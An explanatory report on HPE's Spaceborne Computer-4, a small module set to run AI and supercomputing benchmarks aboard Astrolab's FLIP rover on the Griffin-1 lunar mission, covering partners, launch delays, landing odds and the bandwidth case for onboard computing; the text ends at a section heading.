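# HPE's Spaceborne Computer-4: running AI and supercomputing benchmarks on the Moon

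## What HPE announced and who is involved

Spaceborne Computer-4 is a computer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American maker of servers and supercomputers, has built for use on the Moon. It is a flat module about the size of a graphics card, with a processor, a graphics chip and solid-state storage but no fan. It will travel inside an uncrewed rover, the FLEX Lunar Innovation Platform (FLIP), which a lander is to put down near the lunar south pole. HPE expects the launch in late 2026. HPE and its partners want to run AI programs on the module on the Moon and measure its speed with tests that engineers normally use on supercomputers. HPE has operated computers of this series on and off since 2017 on the International Space Station (ISS), which orbits about 400 kilometres above the Earth, but it has never had a machine on the Moon.

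HPE announced the project in full on October 20, 2026, in a press release titled *HPE Spaceborne Computer to power high performance computing and AI on the Moon*. In the subheading, which Targeted News Service reprinted the next day, HPE says that it, NASA and the consulting firm Deloitte will put AI programs on the machine. On its page about the Spaceborne program, HPE promises "the first high performance computing (HPC) benchmarks on the surface of the Moon". The stated purpose is to find out whether advanced computing suits future missions and "the emerging lunar economy", meaning the business that HPE and others hope to do there.

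HPE's "first" in that sentence applies to the benchmarks, but press accounts claim more. Leong (2026), in *NASA And HPE Are Launching An AI Supercomputer Straight To The Moon*, calls the module itself the first supercomputer bound for the lunar surface. *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the language models as the first to run on the Moon.

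### The terms in the announcement

High-performance computing (HPC) is the kind of heavy numerical calculation people do on supercomputers, such as forecasting the weather or simulating airflow around a wing. A benchmark is a standard task that people run on many machines to compare their speeds. An HPC benchmark on the Moon is a standard supercomputing task run there on a very small machine.

Most of the AI work is inference, which means giving a trained AI model a new input, such as a photograph, and getting an output. Engineers first train the model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Training a large model takes a data center, but inference with a small model can run on a phone, which is why AI on a low-power module inside a rover is feasible. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that chatbots run on,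 learns from text and produces text in answer to a prompt.

HPE and its partners often refer to "the edge". Edge computing means processing data where an instrument collects them, instead of first sending everything to a distant data center.

### What the computer will run

The program of tests has three owners. Tom's Hardware's *HPE says it will run the first supercomputer benchmarks on the Moon* and ITPro's *HPE is taking AI to the moon* (2026) between them report these items:

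- HPE will run supercomputing benchmarks, among them High Performance LINPACK (HPL) and High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). Both time a machine while it solves large systems of equations.
- HPE will test language models with retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which software looks up relevant passages in a store of documents and hands them to the model together with the question. Further tests apply AI models to images.
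- HPE will process data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and yields a three-dimensional map of points. The company lists mapping, navigation, terrain analysis and infrastructure development as uses.
- HPE will deploy an "AI services container". A container is a package that holds a program and everything the program needs in order to run, so that engineers can move it from one machine to another without rebuilding it.
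- NASA will run an experiment with the name Federated Learning for Unbounded and Intelligent Decentralization (FLUID), which coordinates three AI models, one each on Earth, on the ISS and on the Moon.
- NASA will also try out a language model that it has tuned to find and interpret documents stored on board.
- Deloitte will run Silent Shield, its new cybersecurity system, to detect intrusions and other anomalies.

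FLUID is the one item that goes beyond inference. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares what its model has learned, but not the data, so some of FLUID's training would have to happen on the Moon.

Spaceborne Computer-4 appears to be on this trip to run experiments, not to drive the rover. Norm Follett, who directs technical marketing for HPE's space work, described the module as a scientific platform for experiments in a December 2025 episode of HPE's company podcast, *Technology Now*. The image and lidar tests are relevant to navigation, and the models may well produce something a future rover could use. HardverFokusz.hu's *HPE szuperszámítógép indul a Holdra 2026-ban* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, gives the module's mass as 1.2 kilograms. That is about 0.25% of the whole rover's mass, which MIT Technology Review lists as 480 kilograms.

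### Who does what

HPE supplies the module and most of the software around it. The software includes a package for working with computers on the ground and sending data and results securely to Earth, according to ServerNews' *На Луне вот-вот появится почти обычный суперкомпьютер на колёсах* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on HPE's release and the British site The Register. On the ground, Astrolab's mission control in Hawthorne, California, will store data on HPE Private Cloud, servers and software that a customer runs for its own use, and will manage its workloads with HPE's CloudOps. The announcement partly advertises products that HPE sells to ordinary companies, so it makes sense to treat its adjectives with some caution.

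Astrolab, a Californian company, built FLIP, the rover that carries the module. The module has no power supply or radio of its own, so it uses the rover's. FLIP carries 20 payloads, including a lidar mapper, whose data the AI models are to analyze, and a sensor for helium-3, a rare isotope in lunar soil. Earlier in 2026, NASA chose Astrolab to provide rovers for the astronauts of Artemis, its program to return people to the Moon. FLIP is the first of the company's vehicles to fly.

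Astrolab has a commercial interest in Spaceborne Computer-4, which is a trial of offering computing as a service as well as of the hardware. Jaret Matthews, Astrolab's founder and chief executive, told reporters before the announcement that data will be the Moon's most valuable export "for the foreseeable future". Three years earlier, he said in Fierce Network's *HPE, Astrolab will take edge computing to the moon in 2026* that he expected many of the customers who send instruments on Astrolab's rovers to want HPE's computing as a service.

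The rover reaches the surface on Griffin-1, a lander built by the Pittsburgh company Astrobotic. Voyager Technologies, a space and defense company, bought Astrobotic in July 2026, so recent accounts credit the lander to Voyager and older ones to Astrobotic. ServerNews gives the landing site as the area of Mons Mouton, a mountain near the south pole, while HardverFokusz.hu gives it as the Nobile crater, which lies beside the mountain.

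The computer is HPE's, and NASA has two roles in the project. NASA is buying the Griffin-1 delivery under Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS), a program in which it pays private companies to take cargo to the Moon instead of building its own landers. It also wrote FLUID and the document-search test. HPE describes the flight as part of NASA's Moon Base program.

Silent Shield is the only contribution from Deloitte that HPE has announced. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, supplies the lunar module's one terabyte of storage. It also supplied more than 120 terabytes of storage for the refitted Spaceborne Computer-2 that HPE sent to the station in January 2024, according to HPE's *Accelerating space exploration with the Spaceborne Computer*.

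### From a reservation to a finished module

In June 2023, Follett and Matthews outlined a plan to put a Spaceborne Computer on the Moon inside Astrolab's FLEX rover. They were speaking at HPE Discover, HPE's annual customer conference, as Fierce Network reported at the time. HPE and Astrolab then had a reservation agreement for a place on FLEX and a launch in mid-2026, but Follett said they still had to settle business terms and solve "a lot of technical challenges". HPE's own timeline dates the plan to June 18, 2024, when chief executive Antonio Neri announced it at HPE Discover in Las Vegas.

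FLEX is much bigger than FLIP, the rover now due to fly. In 2023 Matthews spoke of FLEX carrying 1,500 kilograms of customer cargo, three times FLIP's total mass. FLIP had replaced FLEX by late 2025, when HPE recorded the podcast with Follett in Barcelona beside an exact replica of the rover. ServerNews describes FLIP as a demonstration project to test technologies that later rovers may use, and Follett pointed out that it has the wheels and solar-panel arrangement planned for FLEX. He said that HPE "had to adapt to the size" of the smaller rover and design a new computer.

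This was a break with the earlier computers, which HPE adapted for the station from servers that any customer could buy. In its press release for the January 2024 flight, HPE (2024) described the machine as "built from commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) servers", meaning ordinary commercial equipment rather than equipment specially made to withstand space. Follett calls Spaceborne Computer-4's lunar module purpose-designed, while Mark Fernandez, HPE's chief scientist for space technologies, says, in ServerNews' account, that it consists mostly of standard mass-produced components. The two descriptions are compatible because HPE designed the module for this rover but used mostly off-the-shelf parts.

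The computer's name also changed. In an earlier article, SpaceNews called the machine bound for the Moon Spaceborne Computer-3 and said it was due "later in the decade". HPE's own numbering has been inconsistent. In the same press release, it called its January 2024 computer both Spaceborne Computer-2 and the third iteration of the series. Others have since counted that machine as the third, which is probably why the lunar one became Spaceborne Computer-4.

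According to the timeline on HPE's program page, by February 12, 2026, Astrolab had the finished module and the two companies had bolted it into FLIP. That is the most solid milestone so far because it involves actual hardware, though it does not show that the computer will work on the Moon. In June HPE brought the design to Discover again, where a reporter for the hardware site ServeTheHome could pick up a module. ServeTheHome's *This is the Storage of Spaceborne Computer 4* has photographs of the housing, without the radiator that will remove its heat, and identifies the storage as a small Kioxia drive of a type found in cheap desktop computers. Follett had given July 2026 as the launch date, but no launch took place that month. By the time of the October 20 release, the date was late 2026, though other dates are also in circulation.

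### What HPE has published and what it has not

The October announcement describes the partners and experiments in detail but gives few details about the machine. HPE says the module is lightweight, self-contained and fanless, with a low-power processor and graphics chip, and that Kioxia supplies a terabyte of flash storage. ServerNews gives the dimensions as 130 by 250 by 25 millimetres, or about 0.8 litres, and reports that the storage consists of two drives holding identical copies of the data. HardverFokusz.hu adds that the processor is 64-bit, which does little to identify it because almost every current processor is.

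HPE has not published the models, speed or power draw of the two chips. When the podcast's host asked for the specifications, Follett described a terabyte of "memory" (meaning storage), a processor with fair performance and "a small GPU" (graphics chip). Follett said it would be the fastest computer at the edge but gave no figure to support the claim.

These gaps make most other questions about the project hard to answer. The speed of the chips limits the benchmark scores and, together with the working memory, determines how large a language model the module can run and how fast it answers. The power draw determines how much of the rover's solar energy each experiment uses. Outsiders can estimate rough bounds from the module's size and comparable hardware on Earth, but they cannot predict a result and then check HPE's measurement against it.

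According to ServerNews, citing The Register, the partner that supplied the computing components asked HPE not to name it because it did not want the public to associate its brand with a failure if the hardware broke down on the Moon.

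## The lander, the rover and the launch date

To get the module onto the lunar surface, a rocket has to launch Griffin-1, the lander has to reach the Moon and touch down upright, and FLIP has to drive off with a working battery and radio. Neither Griffin nor FLIP has ever flown. The launch has also slipped past the date in HPE's October release. *美民間登月任務Griffin-1將啟動 載運數十年來首台美國月球車* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report of December 5 that draws on the magazine Aerospace America, gives the launch date as January.

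### From the launch pad to the first drive

The Griffin-1 lander comes from Pittsburgh and the FLIP rover from California. Technicians will mount the rover on the lander at the launch site in Florida in the last weeks before launch, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic showcases Griffin-1 lander ahead of environmental testing in California* (2026). A SpaceX Falcon Heavy rocket will then send the lander toward the Moon. The trip takes several days, as SpacePolicyOnline reported in June in *Astrobotic Unveils Griffin “Moon Base II” Lander*.

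Griffin-1 depends on its own propulsion during the cruise and descent. Astrobotic's only earlier lander, Peregrine, never attempted a landing because a helium valve failed early in its flight in January 2024. "We are done with valve issues on our landers," John Thornton, then Astrobotic's chief executive, told reporters in June. Griffin-1 has two helium valves of different designs, and both would have to fail to cause the same accident.

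Griffin-1 has to work out its own position as it descends, because the Moon has no satellite positioning like GPS. The lander's computer does this through terrain-relative navigation, which compares camera images of the ground with stored maps. A hazard-detection system builds a three-dimensional picture of the ground below and looks for a spot without boulders or steep slopes. Astrobotic's *Griffin-1 Mission Update* (October 2025) describes a simulator that feeds artificial images and point clouds to both systems through a whole descent. Astrobotic reported that the navigation system determined the lander's position to within a 50-metre radius in trials on Earth. The company has not yet used either system in a real landing.

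After touchdown, FLIP has to roll down a ramp. Astrobotic has checked that the ramps fit the lander, and engineers have practised the drive-off with a test version of the rover. FLIP will then communicate with Astrolab's mission control over its own radio link. If the lander came to rest on its side, the ramps would probably be useless and FLIP would be stuck. The module might still run for a while on the rover's battery if the radio could reach Earth, but the rover could not map anything beyond its immediate surroundings.

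### How FLIP took VIPER's place

NASA originally hired Astrobotic to deliver its Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover (VIPER), which is to look for water ice near the Moon's south pole. The June 2020 contract was worth $199.5 million and set delivery for 2023. By May 2021 the price had risen to $226.5 million because new requirements changed the rover's mass, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic delays Griffin-1 Moon mission to NET July 2026* (2025). SpacePolicyOnline now puts the price at $323 million.

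NASA cancelled VIPER in July 2024. After the loss of Peregrine, the agency worried that Griffin would bring more delays and higher costs. It kept its contract with Astrobotic because it expected to benefit eventually from a working lander. NASA later revived VIPER but moved the rover to one of Blue Origin's Blue Moon MK1 landers, due to fly in 2027.

Astrobotic therefore had a NASA-funded flight with no main payload. Astrolab unveiled FLIP that October at the International Astronautical Congress and already hoped to put it on the flight, according to a report quoted in Behind the Black's *Astrobotic’s Griffin lunar lander gets commercial rover to replace NASA’s VIPER rover*. The two companies announced the deal in February 2025. Thornton said in FOX Weather's *Astrobotic finds new private Moon rover to deliver after NASA pulls plug* that Astrobotic chose Astrolab because it could be ready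 in time and its rover fitted the lander without a redesign of the connections between them. Astrolab designed and built FLIP in about 18 months.

HPE probably got its place on this flight because VIPER was cancelled. The original plan used FLEX, a larger rover that needs a much bigger lander. Astrolab (2025) describes an agreement with SpaceX to land FLEX using Starship "as soon as December 2026". HPE could instead use FLIP, a smaller rover whose lander was already under construction.

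### What the rover is for

FLIP weighs 480 kilograms, which many accounts round up to 500. That is roughly three quarters of the 625 kilograms that Griffin can land. NASA's *Astrobotic's Griffin-1 Lunar Lander* calls FLIP the largest commercial payload ever sent to the lunar surface. The lander also carries a much smaller rover, Astrobotic's CubeRover, and some symbolic cargo, such as a plaque for a project that sends Japanese children's messages to the Moon.

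Most of FLIP's mass is the vehicle itself. When Astrolab presented the design in 2024, it gave the payload capacity as 30 to 50 kilograms, so HPE's 1.2-kilogram module would take up 2 to 4% of it. Four of the 20 or so payloads belong to NASA, whose place on the rover Astrolab (2026) announced in May:

- METAL, a multicolor camera combined with a radiometer, an instrument that measures radiated energy.
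- A laser retroreflector array, a set of mirrors that send a laser beam back to where it came from, so that a spacecraft can measure its distance to the rover.
- A sensor for lunar dust.
- A lidar, apparently the mapper whose data HPE wants to process.

Astrolab is flying FLIP mainly to test parts for bigger vehicles. FLIP has the same battery modules and tires as FLEX, and Astrolab also wants to test its electronics, sensors and software on the Moon. The company plans experiments in driving, perception, navigation and communication, and will study how dust affects the rover. HPE's tests will have to share the rover's time and power with these experiments.

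Astrolab will also use the results to develop the Crewed Lunar Vehicle (CLV-1), its rover for NASA's astronauts. A successful drive with FLIP would give the company practical experience. NASA also chose a rival American company, Lunar Outpost, to develop a rover called Pegasus. Both companies want their rovers on the Moon before the Artemis 4 crew arrives, according to Spaceflight Now's *Next-gen astronaut Moon rovers aim for deployment ahead of Artemis 4 crew* (2026).

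How long FLIP lasts depends largely on whether it survives the lunar night, which is about 14 Earth days long over most of the Moon. Near the pole, the length of day and night depends heavily on the terrain. Astrolab's Jaret Matthews says the main difference between FLIP and the Apollo rovers is a very large battery to get it through the cold and dark. HPE would get roughly two weeks of work if FLIP fails on its first night, and could get months if it survives. Astrolab has never put a vehicle through a lunar night, so it would make sense for HPE to run its most important tests before the first sunset.

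### Nobile Crater or Mons Mouton

Sources differ more on the landing site's name than on its location. NASA's mission page and the December report by 方 call it Mons Mouton, while SpacePolicyOnline and Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) call it Nobile Crater. Mons Mouton is a broad, flat-topped mountain at the edge of the crater, and Space Odyssey Hub's *Griffin Mission 1* describes the site as the Nobile Crater region near Mons Mouton. The February 2025 release, which collectSPACE reproduced, also refers to the Nobile "region".

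The older name is probably left over from the VIPER project. NASA chose the area for VIPER in 2021, and the mountain had no official name until 2023. Mons Mouton is the better name now because it is more specific and NASA, which is paying for the delivery, uses it.

### The tests in California

Griffin-1 spent nearly three months of 2026 in environmental tests at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, according to NASA (2026). The purpose of such tests is to expose weak parts while engineers can still replace them. Griffin-1 went through three main ones:

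- **Sound.** A rocket's engines are loud enough to damage a spacecraft, so engineers subjected the lander to noise of up to 153 decibels, the figure in the headline of Antipov (2026), *153 децибела, вакуум и адский мороз. Лунный модуль выжил*. A loud rock concert reaches about 110 decibels. Because the scale is logarithmic, the sound in the test was some 20,000 times as intense.
- **Vibration.** Engineers shook the lander to imitate the ride on the rocket.
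- **Heat and cold in a vacuum.** For two weeks engineers heated and cooled the lander between 75 °C and minus 100 °C, the range given in Forschung und Wissen's *Mondlander übersteht Härtetest zwischen minus 100 und 75 Grad*. They pumped out the air because air carries heat away, and a spacecraft has to manage without it.

The vacuum test took place in the 25-Foot Space Simulator, which JPL has used since the 1960s for spacecraft from the Ranger Moon probes to Europa Clipper. NASA JPL (2026) published a photograph of a crane moving Griffin-1 into position in the chamber on August 31. On October 13, NASA announced that the lander had passed the test.

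That result makes it less likely that the launch will damage Griffin-1 or that the lander will overheat or freeze on the way. It is much weaker evidence about the landing, which no chamber can reproduce. FLIP was not on the lander during the tests. Astrolab has tested the rover separately, and it will not be attached to the lander until both are in Florida. The main engines may also have been missing, since Thornton first reported their installation in the December 5 account, about two months after the lander left JPL.

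Voyager Technologies bought Astrobotic around the time the tests began. It announced on June 2 that it would pay up to about $300 million in cash and stock, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Voyager Technologies to Acquire Astrobotic in $300 Million Deal*, and completed the purchase in July. The lander business is now called Voyager Lunar Systems, and Thornton runs it as an executive vice president of Voyager. Boucher (2026) reports in *Voyager Technologies Q3 2026 results* that Astrobotic brought in $31 million of Voyager's record $89 million in third-quarter sales.

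### When Griffin-1 will launch

The launch was already three years late when HPE announced its plans in full. In 2020, NASA expected the delivery in 2023. By October 2024, when Astrolab presented FLIP, the target was the end of 2025. A year later, Astrobotic moved it to July 2026. In July 2026, the launch was delayed again, to November at the earliest, according to Voyager Technologies' *Voyager awarded $298M NASA contract under completed Astrobotic acquisition*.

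In October the official dates began to conflict. Ryan Stephan, acting director of the cargo landers office in NASA's Moon Base program, spoke on October 14 at a meeting of the Lunar Surface Innovation Consortium, a group that works on technology for the Moon. Foust (2026) reported in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that Stephan put the launch at the "end of this year, beginning of next year", but the accompanying slides said "no earlier than January 2027". The day before, JPL had announced a launch "later this year". HPE's release, six days after the talk, still gave the date as late 2026.

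Voyager kept to late 2026 for longer still, repeating the date in its quarterly results of November 2, according to sorae's *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (2026). The Japanese report compared the competing dates and found no official reason for a delay. Jspace News also gave late 2026 on November 16. Stephan's spoken answer fit both dates, so the conflict was between the slides and the companies' dates.

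As of December 5, 2026, the launch is due in January 2027, according to 方, so the slides now look right. Thornton says in the same report that the team has installed the main engines and is finishing its work before shipping the lander to the launch site. The launch could still slip, because the lander has to reach Florida, be loaded with FLIP and be mounted on the rocket in at most two months.

### Griffin-1 in NASA's Moon Base program

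The delay matters to NASA because Griffin-1 is an early step in its plan for a permanent base near the Moon's south pole. The three-phase plan, which NASA presented in March 2026 at an event called Ignition, starts with dozens of robotic landers that are meant to test equipment and explore the ground before larger landers bring infrastructure. In May, NASA named the first three landings Moon Base I, II and III. Moon Base I is a Blue Origin lander that has had no way to launch since the company's New Glenn rocket exploded on its pad that month. Griffin-1 is Moon Base II, and IM-3, from the Texan company Intuitive Machines, is Moon Base III.

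Early in 2026, NASA expected up to four commercial landers to launch that year. By late October, only Griffin-1 still had a 2026 launch date, so if it launches in January, none of the four will have flown in 2026. Carlos García-Galán, who manages the Moon Base program, had outlined nine landings for 2027 and ten for 2028. In October, Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, mentioned only the ten in 2028 and called 2027 a year to "ramp up". Jspace News counts four more commercial landers planned for 2027 after Griffin-1.

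### What the record of earlier landers suggests

NASA started CLPS with what it called a "shots on goal" approach: it would buy many fairly cheap deliveries and accept that some would fail. By October 2026 companies had flown four missions under the program, with the results that Foust lists:

| Mission | Company | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | Astrobotic | 2024 | Propulsion failure soon after launch, no landing attempt |
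| IM-1 | Intuitive Machines | 2024 | Landed, but toppled over |
| Blue Ghost 1 | Firefly Aerospace | 2025 | Full success |
| IM-2 | Intuitive Machines | 2025 | Landed, but toppled over and worked for less than a day |

Four missions are far too few to establish a success rate, so one full success among them doesn't mean that Griffin-1 has a 25% chance. If every mission had the same chance of success, one success in four would be compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 1% to about 80% (the 95% confidence interval). Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for very small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives two in six, or one third.

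The missions also didn't all have the same odds of success. Three companies flew three designs, and the two landers that toppled came from the same company. Griffin-1 is the first flight of a new design, but so was Blue Ghost 1, which succeeded completely. Astrobotic also learned from Peregrine. Thornton says that Peregrine's electronics worked as expected, and that the review afterwards looked for possible faults besides the valve that had failed.

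The two valves make a repeat of Peregrine's accident much less likely, but they don't make the landing safer. Astrobotic has no experience of descending to the Moon because Peregrine failed too early, and two of the three CLPS landers that did come down fell over. One of them, IM-2, fell on Mons Mouton, the mountain where Griffin-1 is to land. A toppled lander can still send back some data, which NASA may count as a partial success, but FLIP needs an upright lander. The chance that FLIP gets to drive may be between a third and a half, but this is a guess, and the record is too short to support a more exact figure.

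## What is gained by computing on the rover

HPE and Astrolab say a small computer on the Moon is useful, even though there are far bigger ones on Earth, because radio signals take time to arrive and the link can carry only so much data. Matthews gave both reasons at the briefing before the October announcement, according to *HPE is taking AI to the moon*. The delay alone doesn't justify the module, because it is short enough for people on Earth to work around. Limited bandwidth is a better reason, but how strong a reason it is depends on the speed of FLIP's link, which Astrolab doesn't appear to have published.

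### Signal delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light and take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which is 384,400 kilometres away on average. A driver on Earth who spots a rock in the rover's camera picture sees it 1.3 seconds late, and an order to stop takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. In those 2.6 seconds, a rover moving at one kilometre per hour covers about 70 centimetres. The driver can cope by going slowly and stopping to look.

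The delay to Mars is up to 20 minutes, according to HPE's Mark Fernandez in *Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon*. That is the one-way time over 360 million kilometres, and more than 900 times the delay to the Moon. The picture would take 20 minutes to reach the driver and the order to stop would take another 20 minutes to get back, and in that time the same rover would travel about 670 metres. Nobody can drive that way, so a Mars rover has to find part of its route by itself or spend most of its time waiting.

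In its publicity for the first Spaceborne Computer, HPE apparently conceded that processing data on Earth works for research on the Moon, because communication is almost immediate, and that problems start farther out. Tech Observer and Digitalisation World carried nearly identical passages to this effect. The same reasoning still applies to the Moon today. ServeTheHome also justifies the new module by the needs of "distant missions".

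The delay argument therefore makes sense mainly if the flight is a rehearsal for future missions, which is partly how HPE presents it. Follett described the Moon in the podcast as a way station to Mars. The short delay makes the Moon a good place to rehearse, because engineers can notice a bad answer within seconds and step in. They could delay their commands by 20 minutes to imitate Mars more closely.

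Delay would matter more for a faster rover. At ten kilometres per hour, a rover travels about seven metres during the 2.6-second delay, and Follett expects FLEX to be the fastest rover yet on the Moon. Astrolab may well want its later vehicles to brake for obstacles without waiting for Earth, which would require a fast, reliable obstacle detector but probably not a language model.

### The two Soviet rovers

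Fernandez also said that the Soviet Union lost two rovers to operator errors caused by the time delay. Fernandez presumably meant Lunokhod 1 and Lunokhod 2, which crews in Crimea drove on the Moon by remote control in the early 1970s. The remark is wrong about Lunokhod 1 and at best partly right about Lunokhod 2.

Lunokhod 1 landed in November 1970 on a mission planned for three months. It operated for about ten and drove roughly ten kilometres before it stopped transmitting in September 1971. The failure is usually attributed to its radioactive heat source, which had run down and could no longer keep the rover warm at night, rather than to its drivers.

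Lunokhod 2 landed in January 1973 and drove about 39 kilometres in four months. In May its crew on Earth drove it into a crater, where its open lid, which carried the solar panel, touched the wall and picked up soil. When the crew later closed the lid, soil fell onto the radiator and the rover overheated. This was an operator error, though the signal delay may have contributed to the contact with the wall. But the crew had time to decide whether to close the lid, and a faster signal wouldn't have shown them that soil would fall onto the radiator.

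The Lunokhod drivers worked from a series of still images, each of which took several seconds or more to arrive over a low-bandwidth link. The slow images were probably a bigger handicap than the signal's travel time between the Moon and Earth.

Fernandez might have meant the two small rovers that the Soviet Union sent to Mars in 1971, since he had just been discussing Mars. Neither rover drove, because one lander crashed and the other stopped transmitting within minutes of touching down. Follett made a similar mistake in HPE's podcast when he called FLIP's wheels the first on the Moon since 1972. Lunokhod 2 arrived in 1973, and China and India have landed rovers since then.

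### The 18-hour download

HPE's best evidence for the bandwidth argument comes from the International Space Station. In a footnote to its January 2024 release, HPE uses data from March 2022 to compare transmission times for a life-sciences experiment. Sending the 2.8 gigabytes of raw data to Earth took about 18 hours. When Spaceborne Computer-2 analyzed the data on board, it produced a 92-kilobyte file that took about two seconds to send.

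Sending 2.8 gigabytes (22.4 billion bits) in 64,800 seconds requires a rate of about 346 kilobits per second. Sending the small file (736,000 bits) in two seconds requires about 368 kilobits per second. Since HPE rounded the times, these are effectively the same speed, roughly 350 kilobits per second. The entire gain therefore came from sending about 30,000 times less data, which is the reduction HPE claims in the release.

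HPE has also published a version in which the raw data was 1.8 gigabytes and took 12.2 hours to transmit, or about 328 kilobits per second. The result was still 92 kilobytes, about 20,000 times smaller than the raw data. The dataset size differs between the versions, but the explanation for the gain is the same.

The comparison overstates the computer's speed because the two seconds cover only the transmission, not the analysis. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise drives innovation at the extreme edge* (2022), a summary of 24 experiments on the station, claims a reduction from "months and days, to minutes", and minutes is the fairer figure for the whole job.

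The 18 hours also depend on how much of the station's link the experiment could use. The station has been able to send up to 600 megabits per second to Earth since 2019, and sending the raw data at that rate would take 37 seconds. The experiment evidently had only a tiny share of that capacity or used a slower channel. This still constrains researchers, but NASA could ease the constraint by allocating more bandwidth.

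The same applies to the Moon in the long run. In 2013, NASA sent data from lunar orbit to Earth by laser at 622 megabits per second, so a fast link is possible, but the distance makes it expensive. Follett says that moving data by satellite costs about ten times as much as on the ground, and that between the Moon and the Earth it will cost a hundred times as much. He admits that the estimates vary and gives no source for them. He also has a product to sell, so his figures are best treated as a rough guess.

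### From the rover to Hawthorne

Spaceborne Computer-4 connects to FLIP's internal network by Ethernet. The rover's radio then sends the results from an antenna above the solar panel to dishes in different parts of the world, because the Earth's rotation takes the Moon out of any one dish's view for about half of each day. The dishes relay the data to Astrolab's mission control in Hawthorne, and commands to the rover take the opposite route.

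Follett says HPE will have only short slices of time on this link and describes the bandwidth as "very limited". The module will therefore work in batches, running each experiment without supervision, saving the results and sending them when the next communication window opens.

From the landing site at Mons Mouton, Earth stays within a few degrees of the horizon and drops out of sight for part of each month as the Moon's orientation toward Earth shifts. A rover there can't use a direct link to Earth during those periods, but a computer on board could keep working if it had power.

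HPE's private cloud servers in Hawthorne do not have the mass and power limits of a 1.2-kilogram module, so any data that reach Hawthorne in time are better processed there. The module is useful for data that would otherwise arrive too late or never leave the Moon.

That could be a lot of data for the link, because FLIP's 20 payloads presumably share it with each other and the rover's status reports. Follett also says that Astrolab designed FLIP to work for only one lunar day, about two weeks. If HPE got one hour per day at the space station's 350 kilobits per second, it could send about 158 megabytes per day, or 2.2 gigabytes in the two weeks, which is less than the one dataset in the station example.

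### Lidar and camera data over such a link

Neither company appears to have published how much data FLIP's lidar and cameras will produce, so the table assumes typical equipment. The lidar records 300,000 points per second at 16 bytes per point, and the color camera has five megapixels. The height map covers a 50-metre square, with a two-byte height every ten centimetres. The link speeds are the station's 350 kilobits per second and two faster rates for comparison.

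| Data | Size | At 350 kilobits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute of raw lidar points | 288 MB | 1 hour 50 minutes | 38 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Height map made from those points | 0.5 MB | 11 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| One uncompressed picture | 15 MB | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| The same picture, compressed | 1 MB | 23 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
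| A short written description of it | 1 KB | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |

The case for processing on the rover is strongest for lidar. At 350 kilobits per second, sending the raw points from one minute of scanning would take nearly two hours of HPE's daily transmission time, while sending the height map, which is about 580 times smaller, would take seconds. That reduction is far short of 30,000 times, but it would make lidar practical on a slow link.

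The gain is less clear for pictures. Ordinary image compression, which needs no AI, already shrinks the picture about 15 times, and an hour per day would be enough to send some 158 compressed pictures. A written description is a thousand times smaller than the compressed picture but leaves out nearly everything a geologist would want to see. Follett's example is more promising. FLIP will take pictures continuously, and the computer is to compare them and pick out what has changed. That could work well for choosing which pictures to send.

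A slow link also lengthens the delay, as the table shows. At 350 kilobits per second, a driver would wait 23 seconds for one compressed picture, nine times as long as the signal's round trip. An onboard computer could shorten that wait by sending a smaller picture or a list of obstacles, which is probably the best argument for using one to help with driving on the Moon.

### The raw data left behind

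Nobody on Earth can check or reanalyze raw data that stay on the Moon. If the software reports a rock that isn't there, an engineer can catch the mistake by requesting the picture, but if it misses a real rock or discards a picture because nothing seems to have changed, there is no report to make anyone suspicious. Scientists also go back to old data with new methods and questions, which they can't do with a 92-kilobyte summary produced to answer an earlier question.

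AI models make this worse because their errors can look convincing. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Roser Almenar, who studies AI and space law at the University of Valencia, warns that such systems can produce misleading information and that a seemingly small error in space can have serious consequences.

The module can store raw data, so the team could request a particular scan days later. But a terabyte would hold only about 58 hours of scanning by the lidar assumed above, and sending it all to Earth at 350 kilobits per second would take about 265 days without a break. Any data not sent before FLIP stops working is lost unless someone retrieves the drive.

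HPE could limit the damage by sending a random sample of the raw data along with the results. A tenth of the assumed daily hour would be enough to send about 15 compressed pictures, or some 200 over two weeks. That is enough to reveal an error that affects one picture in ten, but not a rare one.

### Who will drive FLIP

The computer will most likely not steer the rover. Follett compares the module with HPE's computers on the station, which he says have "nothing to do with the avionics", the electronics that control a spacecraft. The module also works in batches and saves its results for the next communication window, which suggests that they aren't used for driving, although it could in principle send the rover instructions over their shared network.

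*Astrolab's FLIP rover to run first large language models on the moon* is less clear about whether drivers will use the models' output. It says the models will analyze camera and lidar data "to aid safe navigation", but it also describes the work as experiments to prove the technology and leaves greater autonomy to future missions. Astrolab plans "autonomous mobility operations" with FLIP, but its announcement doesn't connect them with HPE's module, and the rover has its own driving software to test.

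An obvious test would be to have the models choose a route without acting on it, then compare it with the route the drivers in Hawthorne took. This would cost little, add no risk to the rover, and could show how often the models would have driven FLIP into danger. HPE and Astrolab haven't announced such a test or said what would count as a good result.

NASA plans to give a computer much more control in another mission, CADRE, which is due to fly on the IM-3 lander. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Exploring the Moon Will Require Rovers That Can Think for Themselves*, three small rovers will receive a single instruction and decide together how to explore a patch of ground. They will spend about two weeks mapping on the side of the Moon that faces Earth, where the signal delay is the same 1.3 seconds.

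## What HPE's earlier computers on the space station showed

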